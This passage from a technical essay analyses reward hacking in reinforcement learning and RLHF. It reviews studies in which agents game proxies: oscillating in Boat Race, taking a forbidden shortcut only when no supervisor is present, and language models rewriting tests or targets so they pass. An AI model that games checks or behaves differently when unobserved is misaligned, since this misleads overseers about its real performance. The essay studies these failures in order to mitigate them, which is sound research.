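$$D \le \frac{1-p_0}{\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

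With $p_0 = 0.6$ and $\beta = 20$, the divergence is at most 0.02 and the probability of a hack stays within 10 percentage points of its starting value. The penalty is valuable if the reference policy hacks 2 percent of the time, because the trained policy then hacks at most 12 percent of the time. But if the reference policy hacks 40 percent of the time, the penalty preserves the problem, and the trained policy still hacks at least 30 percent of the time.

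Ackermann and colleagues proposed another penalty, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. It also depends only on the checker's reward. If a faulty checker accepts every response, the reward is constant, so the penalty has no effect even when most responses are wrong.

A third penalty can do harm by keeping the relative probability of two accepted responses near its value in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct response and a hack a 50 percent probability each, and training happens to raise the correct response to 80 percent. Both responses pass, so the reward doesn't counteract the penalty, which pulls the correct response back towards 50 percent.

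### Corrupted rewards

An older theorem covers every agent that learns from reward, including agents that allow for errors in the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent moving between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its world. If the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret that any agent can have.

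The proof resembles the label swap. For any world, Everitt and colleagues construct a mirror world in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects 70 units of true reward over 100 steps in the first world, it collects 30 in the mirror world.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A person can see that standing in the shower isn't housework. The robot could ignore the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't determine from its observations alone whether the shower reward or the cake reward is the corrupt one.

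Everitt and colleagues then ask what assumptions would help. They suppose that some states are safe from corruption, at most $q$ of the others are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even under these assumptions, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward may settle on a corrupt state, because nothing it observes marks that state as corrupt. Its regret can then be close to the maximum.

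Richer feedback solves the problem by supplying the missing information about the goal. Suppose the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If it can check every state from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states, it can learn the true reward. With one corrupt state ($q = 1$), checking from three states is enough because the two accurate reports outnumber the false one.

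The other escape uses no extra feedback. A quantilising agent doesn't go to the state with the highest observed reward but picks at random among all states above a threshold. If there are $|S|$ states, at most $q$ of them corrupt, and the agent sets its threshold accordingly, its long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. The agent avoids corruption only because good states far outnumber corrupt ones, which is an assumption about the task.

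In an experiment on a small grid, the true reward that quantilising agents earned depended heavily on the number of goal tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning agent earned an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009, while quantilising agents with different thresholds earned true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilising agents earned only between 0.05 and 0.38.

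A more ordinary kind of randomness helped much less. An agent that favored high-scoring actions but didn't always choose the best one earned a true reward of 0.11 with four goal tiles. Everitt and colleagues point out that if many actions lead to a corrupt state, choosing actions at random leads there too. A quantilising agent randomizes over states instead, so the number of ways into a corrupt state doesn't matter.

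They also speculate, but didn't test, that a quantilising agent in CoastRunners willing to give up about 20 percent of the score could choose at random from a large range of winning strategies. This approach would work only if most of the strategies above the threshold involved racing.

### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Designers usually have some feedback about the goal, and the amount of feedback limits what training can achieve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a limit in a simplified model of RLHF.

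In their model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability $p$. People have compared $M$ pairs of responses, and the developers use the comparisons to improve on a base policy that chooses without regard to true reward. If the new policy's average KL divergence from the base policy is at most $K$, its average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

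$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. One depends on how far the policy moves from the base policy, since it must concentrate on unusually good responses to gain reward. A divergence of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even for someone who knows every true reward.

The data set the other limit. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can at most choose the best of those. The highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Here $N$ is about $2pM$, or $1 + 2pM$ if we include the option of gaining nothing.

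The largest possible gains for $\sigma = 1$ are:

| Relevant comparisons, $pM$ | $K=2$ | $K=8$ | $K=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

With $pM = 1{,}000$, the logarithm is about 7.6 and the cap is about 3.9, no matter how large $K$ is. With no comparisons, the cap is zero, so changing the policy by any amount gains nothing on average. A generic fix can change $K$, but raising $M$ requires more feedback. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$ because a smaller budget wastes feedback and a larger one risks optimizing errors in the proxy.

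The model leaves out most of what makes learning from feedback efficient. Its rewards are independent, so learning that people dislike one rude answer gives no information about other rude answers, whereas a real reward model can generalize between them. The model's base policy also ignores quality, but a language model trained on human writing already favours sensible answers. The model assumes, too, that the developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing their rewards or the future prompts. The figure of 3.9 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any actual system.

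Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with data, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gain each could produce. For the smallest models, with noiseless comparisons, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

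### Real errors have structure

One objection to Proposition 4.3 is that it requires a fix to work under every labelling, including ones that no one would want. Under one such labelling, a program that sorts any list is a hack and a program that memorizes the test answers is correct. Another is the mirror world, in which every good state becomes bad. A fix could fail in all of these cases and still work in every case that arises in practice.

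This is a fair objection, and some evidence supports it. Many checkers make errors that don't systematically favour any wrong behaviour. Suppose a checker passes a fraction $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and fails a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, regardless of what else the responses contain. A policy whose responses are correct with probability $a$ then passes with probability

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,a.$$

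Suppose wrong answers pass at rate $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and correct answers fail at rate $\rho^- = 0.2$. A policy that is correct half the time then passes 45 percent of the time, and one that is correct 80 percent of the time passes 66 percent of the time, so the better policy still scores higher. As long as the two error rates sum to less than 1, such errors don't cause an objective failure, but they do weaken the signal, which is a problem for the optimizer.

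Models can learn despite a lot of noise in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40 percent of its questions scored 72.0 percent on a math test, compared with 75.9 percent without the flips. This tolerance varies, and another model collapsed when 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards.

Errors that favour specific wrong programs can be mild too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one group of small models on a standard set of Python tasks with about three tests each, and a comparison group on the same tasks with about a hundred automatically generated tests each. Zhang then evaluated both groups on new tasks, using the larger kind of test suite. In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the wrongly accepted programs that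 Zhang audited had real bugs. But the group trained with weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower on the new tasks.

Zhang's evidence suggests that training rewarded mistakes the models already made without teaching them to seek out weak tests. The share of wrongly accepted programs started near its long-run level and didn't grow. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger or longer-trained models could still learn to exploit weak tests.

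Other errors are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, planted errors in the checker for an arithmetic task. When the checker accepted any response containing the trigger word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. When it instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from using it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

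Structure therefore weakens the worst-case argument, but it doesn't mean that a generic fix will help, because a fix has to suit the errors that are present. "The errors are random" and "the reference policy rarely hacks" are claims about how the proxy relates to the goal. Someone who knows that either claim is true has information that isn't in the training record, and can use it to rule out some of the labellings in the proof.

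### Three routes by which a generic fix can help

A generic fix can help by weakening the optimization, by keeping the policy close to something that already reflects the goal, or by relying on a correct assumption about where the reward is wrong.

Weakening the optimization helps when a proxy is a good guide to modest improvements but a bad guide to extreme ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a proxy that carries limited information about the true reward. In their model, a fully capable optimizer of such a proxy can do worse than a policy chosen with no information, which is useless but harmless. Under a mild condition, however, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of optimization do better than the uninformed policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and describe KL penalties and early stopping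 as practical ways of limiting optimization.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable strength exists but gives no method for finding it. Designers who try several strengths to find one that works need some way to measure the true reward. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy can need an enormous amount of information to be safe under full optimization, but their main proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. They extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes and leave broader kinds of generalization as an open question.

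Restricting which policies the system can choose is another way to limit optimization. In the house-cleaning example, a proxy that rewarded cleaning only the attic and the bedroom did no harm, but that changes if the robot can choose its plan at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. This policy averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

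Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorems, one of them in corrected form. A proxy is harmless if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. On a large enough set of policies, such as all random mixtures of actions, a harmless proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that it treats every policy as equally good. On a finite set of policies, a harmless imperfect proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case. Which proxies are harmless still depends on the true reward, so choosing one requires some information about the goal.

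Anchoring differs because the anchor itself contains information about the goal. A KL penalty towards a policy that rarely hacks keeps hacks rare, as the calculation with a 2 percent starting rate showed. Formal guarantees for this approach need a similar condition. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the proxy correlates with the intended goal on the reference policy's behaviour. That correlation can fail anywhere else, so staying close to the reference policy keeps training where the proxy is informative. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the resulting guarantee is weak against a proxy chosen to be as harmful as possible.

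A KL penalty both weakens optimization and draws the policy towards a reference policy. If early stopping works as well as the penalty at the same distance from the reference, the benefit probably comes from limiting how far the policy moves, and the penalty's pull towards the reference adds little.

The remaining route depends on an assumption about the errors. Quantilising relies on the assumption that corrupt states are few compared with good ones. Ackermann and colleagues connect their preference for flat regions of the reward to a more accurate reward, but their proof requires, among other conditions, that the true reward change smoothly with the action. That is plausible for a robot arm, where a slightly different push usually has a slightly different result, but less so for code, where changing one character can make a correct program wrong.

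An engineer could write any of these fixes without knowing the task, but whether a fix corrects the objective depends on conditions in the task that its code doesn't specify. Some tasks meet those conditions, so a generic fix can correct a wrong objective, though it rarely does. When an entropy bonus, a curiosity bonus, a dense reward or a KL penalty has reduced reward hacking, whether the same fix should work on another task depends on which of the three routes was responsible.

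## What better optimizers do with a wrong reward

To improve a trained system, engineers often start with a larger network or a longer training run. Both changes tend to raise the proxy reward. If the proxy ranks some unwanted behaviour highest, they also make training more likely to find that behaviour. Researchers have tested this by keeping a wrong reward fixed and strengthening the optimizer.

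### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study of the problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars through traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known errors for these tasks, as well as the true rewards, so they could track both. Some proxies gave a consideration too little weight, others measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road.

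The main experiment varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a particular size.

One of the abrupt changes happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want a short average commute, but the proxy measures average speed. Small policies let their car merge, which briefly slows the traffic behind it, while large policies stop the car on the ramp indefinitely. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and all ten drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays on the ramp and the other nine drive at 25, the average is 22.5, so the proxy is higher even though the tenth car never finishes its commute.

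The
 objective caused this failure, because the proxy reward is higher when the ramp is blocked than when cars merge. The small policies behaved well only because they hadn't found the highest-scoring behaviour. Engineers who tested only small policies would have had little warning, since the true reward dropped suddenly as policies got larger.

Pan and colleagues also strengthened the optimizer in other ways. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of acceleration lowered it in the traffic task, and more accurate infection data lowered it slightly in the epidemic task. The last two results are weaker evidence of reward hacking, because the proxy reward stayed about the same.

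More capable policies can sometimes earn more true reward even when they are trained on a wrong one. In Riverraid, where the true reward was the game score, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies shot less, but they flew much better and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so the true reward rose.

In the insulin task, larger policies gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's medical risk. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward measured the expected cost to a patient with little money, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might consider the same policy an improvement.

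Hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and correlated the two rewards across the runs. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward later fell. Such a correlation describes what a policy already does, so it gives little information about behaviour that only a stronger optimizer would find.

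They also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50. A policy can differ greatly from a trusted one because it is worse or because it is better.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

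Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of how this happens in training.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its average return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies, and the proxy and the true reward form an angle. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. But no frequency can fall below zero, so the set of possible policies has edges. When training reaches an edge, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

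Suppose a cleaning robot starts by dividing its time equally between the kitchen, the attic and standing idle. The owner values an hour in the kitchen at 3 and an hour in the attic at 2, but the proxy reward has these two numbers the wrong way round. Idling is worth nothing under either. If training always follows the steepest rise in the proxy, it goes through these stages:

| Stage | Kitchen | Attic | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
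|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No idle time left | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

At first the robot replaces idling with cleaning, which raises both rewards. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic.

Reaching an edge doesn't always make the true reward fall, because the new direction may still increase it. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments with random pairs of rewards and varied the strength of optimization, in one version by changing the weight of an entropy bonus. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

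Their explanation leads to a rule for stopping early. Let $\eta_i$ be the list of action frequencies at step $i$ of training, and $g_0$ the rate at which the proxy rises per unit of change in those frequencies before training meets an edge. If the engineer believes that the proxy and the true reward are at most $\theta$ degrees apart, she stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1}) - J_R(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < g_0 \sin\theta.$$

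For the robot, the two rewards are about 38 degrees apart, and the sine of 38 degrees is 0.62. When the idle time runs out, the proxy's rate of increase drops to 33 percent of $g_0$. This is below 62 percent, so the rule stops training at a true reward of 2.4, before the true reward falls to 2. The robot could earn 3 by working only in the kitchen, but training doesn't reach that because stopping early leaves the proxy's error uncorrected.

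The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and setting that limit requires information about the goal. An engineer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would let training continue to the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward.

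In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle. If the robot's owner did prefer the attic, the proxy would be right, and stopping early would leave her with 2.6 instead of 3.

### Language models on the gridworlds

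*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, by Çağatan and Zhao, studies language models in the small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed. The model reads the grid as text, writes out its reasoning and chooses one move at a time. Training uses only the visible reward, not the performance function, which Çağatan and Zhao call the hidden reward. They cut the episodes from 100 steps to 50 to save computation.

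They trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each starting grid, GRPO samples several attempts, four in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training covered four tasks:

- In Boat Race, the agent should sail laps but can collect the same reward by going back and forth over one arrow tile.
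- In Absent Supervisor, it should take a long path to a goal instead of a short one across a forbidden tile. The visible reward penalizes the tile only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is.
- In Island Navigation, it should reach a goal without walking into water, which ends the episode.
- In Distributional Shift, it should reach a goal without walking into lava, including when the lava has moved.

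Çağatan and Zhao treat the visible and hidden rewards as identical in the last two tasks, so those test whether training works when the reward is right. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on every task. Afterwards the results were:

| Task | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Boat Race | The 7B and 14B models go back and forth, earning about 22 visible and close to 0 hidden |
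| Absent Supervisor | Two of three 7B runs earn about 25 visible and 10 hidden; the 14B model earns about 40 and 25 |
| Island Navigation | Most runs walk into the water; one 14B run reaches the goal and earns about 45 |
| Distributional Shift | Training succeeds |

The 14B runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor ended before training had settled, because of the cost.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several changes to training. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares moves made from the same position, so it can give credit to single steps as well as whole episodes. In an exploration prompt, they told the model to value unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. They also showed the model its last ten steps instead of two, in case that helped it detect that it was repeating itself.

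| Change | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | All four | The exploits remain; one 14B run solves Island Navigation |
| GiGPO | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | Same behaviour as with GRPO |
| Exploration prompt | Absent Supervisor | More exploration at first, then the same unsafe path |
| Longer history | Absent Supervisor | Same unsafe path |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.01 | All four | No improvement |

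Raising the entropy weight to 0.1 made training fail. The model wrote incoherent text, and its reward swung between large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the entropy bonus made the agent vary its choice of words, but that the agent needed to commit to a different route for many steps.

They attribute the failure to poor exploration, arguing that the models are competent enough to find some rewarding behaviour almost at once and then settle on it before discovering the safe policy. If they are right, the optimizer caused the failure, and a better exploration method should help.

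### Checking the diagnosis

The diagnosis depends on how much visible reward the intended policy would have earned. In Boat Race, perfect laps and perfect back-and-forth movement both earn 25 in 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao also tested Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, without training it on the task. It sailed laps and earned an average visible reward of 24.1, while the trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth.

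The difference of about two points is a small optimization failure that a model could remove by going back and forth with fewer mistakes. The objective rewards going back and forth as much as sailing laps. Çağatan and Zhao call sailing laps the globally optimal policy, but that is true only for the hidden reward. Their table also lists the maximum visible reward as about 50, which is the maximum for 100-step episodes and makes 22 look much further from the best score than it is.

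The paper attributes the result partly to GRPO's scoring of whole episodes. It doesn't test GiGPO on Boat Race, but GiGPO probably wouldn't have helped, because the two behaviours earn the same reward on each move as well as over a whole episode. Even an agent that explored enough to discover laps would have no reason to keep sailing them.

Absent Supervisor is more complicated. In the task code by Leike and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 50, each move costs 1 and the forbidden tile costs 30. The short path takes three moves and the long one takes nine. The long path therefore always earns 41, while the short path earns 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one. The hidden reward for the short path is 17 either way. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, which gives these averages:

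| Policy | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 32 | 17 |
| Always take the long path (intended) | 41 | 41 |
| Take the short path only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

If a model always takes the short path, it scores 9 points less than the intended policy, so Çağatan and Zhao are right to diagnose an optimization failure. But a perfect optimizer would not choose the intended policy either. It would behave well under supervision and take the short path otherwise, which is a failure of the objective.

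Judging by their scores, the 7B and 14B models seem to have failed in these two ways. The 7B runs scored about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden reward, each 7 points below what a model would get by always taking the short path. That fits a model that takes the short path every time and makes some mistakes. The 14B model scored about 40 and 25, each 4 points below what it would get by taking the short path only when unsupervised.

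The 14B model must also have found the long path, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the models never discover it. No episode on the short path can earn more than 17 hidden reward, so to average 25 the model must have taken the long path in at least a third of episodes. More exploration would not have given the model an incentive to take the long path when unsupervised, because the short path then earns 6 points more.

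Better optimization still helped here. The larger model earned more hidden reward than the smaller one because the visible reward correctly penalizes the short path in supervised episodes. The improvement stops at a hidden reward of 29, while the intended policy earns 41.

Island Navigation is an optimization failure. The shortest route to the goal earns 46, far more than any walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models mistake water for the goal, and that GRPO then reinforces the mistake because drowning quickly costs fewer steps than wandering about. (The task code lists a penalty of 50 for entering the water, but the untrained 14B model averaged −2.1 with no variation between seeds. That fits a walk of about two steps into the water with no penalty. The visible reward therefore seems to understate the danger, though it still ranks the goal far above the water.)

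Larger models, GiGPO and the entropy bonus also failed to reliably fix the problem in Island Navigation, where the reward favours the right behaviour. So their failure on the other tasks is weak evidence that a wrong reward was to blame. They may not have made the models explore enough. GRPO compared only four attempts at a time, and they would rarely have included an unusual route.

A more informative experiment would first find a change that reliably solves Island Navigation and then apply it to Boat Race and Absent Supervisor. Increasing model size comes closest, since one 14B run solved Island Navigation. On Absent Supervisor, the 14B model came within 4 points of the highest visible reward and still took the short path when unsupervised. But this compares one successful run with another that hadn't finished training. The task rules are stronger evidence than the results of any attempted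 fix, because they show that the visible reward doesn't favor the intended policy in Boat Race or Absent Supervisor, whatever method is used to maximize it.

Çağatan and Zhao did make one change that supplied the goal. Without training or a description of the task, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −20 visible and −9 hidden reward in Boat Race. Going back and forth would have earned 25, so the model was failing at the task more than exploiting it. When the prompt told it to complete laps, the averages rose to 7 visible and 22 hidden. It still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which worked out the laps from the grid alone, so it lacked more than knowledge of the goal.

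### Whether RLVR finds hacks or inherits them

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. Better data might prevent hacks that are already common in the model before RLVR, but clean data would not be enough if RLVR finds hacks by itself. Two studies from 2026 help distinguish these cases.

In a logic-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, a weak checker accepts a list of train names in place of a rule. The results suggest that RLVR can make a rare hack common. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the gap between passing answers and genuine rules appeared only after about 250 training steps and reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The model may have used the hack from the start, but too rarely to produce a visible gap.

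Published models offer similar but weaker evidence. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used the shortcut on none of 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had a longer RLVR run in the same setup, used it on 13. Giving a model more computation when it answers can also help it find the shortcut. GPT-5 mini used it on no puzzles at the low reasoning setting, on 32 at medium and on more than 80 at high.

A more capable model doesn't always hack more. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 puzzles, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano used it on 368. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 came in the harder half of the puzzles. The larger model could solve more of those honestly, so it had less to gain from the shortcut. But in the traffic task, the hack earned more reward than even good driving, and only the larger policies found it.

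*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) investigated where reward hacks come from by varying the model's earlier training. In its task, the model must write an expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing its answer and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem.

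With RLVR alone, two of eight models learned to cheat, and the others got better at the actual task. Khalifa and Khan's team then took the models that hadn't cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying RLVR. The team had kept every example that passed the test, including some that cheated, about 1.2 percent of the total. After training on the examples, the models still almost never cheated. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96 percent of its responses, while Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated, despite having the same examples and reward.

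The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from RLVR alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. RLVR can therefore amplify a hack the model picked up from data or produce one without such examples.

This growth from almost nothing may still fit the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analysed, in which hacks become more common on a given prompt only if they already make up more than half of its passing responses. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, every passing response is a hack, so hacks meet this condition however rare they are. A habit learned on hard problems may then spread to easier ones, because the same network handles both. This would also explain why Helff and colleagues found so many shortcuts on the harder puzzles.

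Khalifa and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B after removing the cheating examples. Cheating stayed near zero throughout RLVR, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any version they tried. The proxy reward hadn't changed, so a policy that always rewrote the test would still have earned close to 1, more than the honest model did. It helped here that training didn't find this hack, but a longer run or a stronger optimizer might.

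They also tried to suppress cheating during RLVR in the model that had seen the bad examples. All their methods brought cheating below 20 percent, but the effects on the true reward varied widely. A strict instruction not to alter the tests drove the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 40 percent. Reducing the reward whenever the model had cheated let the true reward recover and keep improving. This penalty requires only a program that detects file tampering, while removing the bad examples requires checking the true answers, but only once, before RLVR begins.

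The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of solutions that passed the visible tests by exploiting them, for instance by copying the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after RLVR. With the cheating penalty, it was as low as 15 percent. Another language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

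*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same number task with a higher share of cheating demonstrations, 10 percent. A model trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to exploit the tests. A model trained on both the test reward and the demonstrations cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. The demonstrations were mostly honest, so they carried information about the goal that the test reward lacked.

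## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for staying random, so training can't settle completely on the behaviour with the highest proxy reward. If that behaviour is a hack, the bonus makes it less common, but spreads the probability taken from it over every other behaviour, good or bad.

### The one-step solution

Suppose the policy makes a single choice and action $a$ earns proxy reward $r(a)$. Training with an entropy bonus maximizes

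$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \tau H(\pi),$$

where researchers call the weight $\tau$ the temperature. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. That is true only if $r(a) - \tau\log\pi(a)$ is the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\tau}}.$$

An action that scores $\delta$ more than another is therefore $e^{\delta/\tau}$ times as likely. This ratio is above 1 at every temperature, so the highest-scoring action stays the most likely.

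Suppose a hack scores 1.0 and the intended action scores 0.8. The policy chooses the hack about 88 percent of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 55 percent of the time at $\tau = 1$. Higher temperatures bring the split closer to even, but the hack always remains more likely.

Real policies also have many useless actions. If we add 1,000 actions that score 0, the intended action's share peaks at about 13 percent, near $\tau = 0.12$. At $\tau = 1$, the useless actions get more than 99 percent of the probability. The same problem arises at every word a language model generates, because its vocabulary is very large. *PAEC* (2026) points out that raising entropy uniformly can move probability to words in which the model had little confidence.

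When the proxy scores several responses equally, an entropy bonus favours giving them equal probability. If a checker accepts one correct program and nine versions of a hack, the best policy under this objective hacks in 90 percent of its passing responses, compared with 10 percent if the checker accepts nine correct programs and one hack.

In Boat Race, a small entropy bonus on the boat's moves would help. The best policy would then go forward or back from each arrow tile with equal probability, making about half as much progress as a boat sailing laps. The word-level bonus in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* brought no such improvement.

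### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, the bonus also counts the randomness available later. A policy can score higher by giving up some reward now to reach a state where it can act randomly without losing much reward.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, it earns 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever number it picks.

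At a temperature of 1, we can add the entropy to the reward by hand. In the good state the agent has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, which has an entropy of $\log 0.2 = -1.61$. (Entropy can be negative for a continuous choice.) In the bad state it can use the full width of 2, with an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.69$. Ignoring a small discount for later rewards, the totals are

$$1 - 1.61 = -0.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 + 0.69 = -0.31.$$

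The bad state scores higher, although the original reward correctly favours the good one. The good state would score higher at temperatures below about 0.87.

An entropy bonus can similarly favour the intended behaviour when the reward is wrong. Suppose the hack earns 1.0 and leaves no further choices, while the intended behaviour earns 0.8 and leads to three more steps, each with two equally good actions. The bonus for these choices is $3\tau\log 2$, or about $2.08\tau$, so the intended behaviour scores higher when the temperature $\tau$ is above about 0.1. If the hack had the three free choices instead, the bonus would increase its lead.

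Zhang and colleagues prove that such effects can be arbitrarily large. For any state in a task with continuous actions, they can add further states that make the best policy under the bonus follow any chosen distribution at the original state, without changing the best policy in the absence of the bonus. They use this to show that the bonus can make the worst policy look best, but the chosen distribution could also be the intended behaviour. Whether the bonus moves the policy toward or away from that behaviour depends on how many good options follow each choice, which has no general connection with what the designers want.

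Their experiments compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that includes an entropy bonus, with PPO as the baseline without one. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. In one state they examined, the vehicle was about to leave its path, and only a narrow range of actions would bring it back. SAC steered further away, towards states where it could act more randomly.

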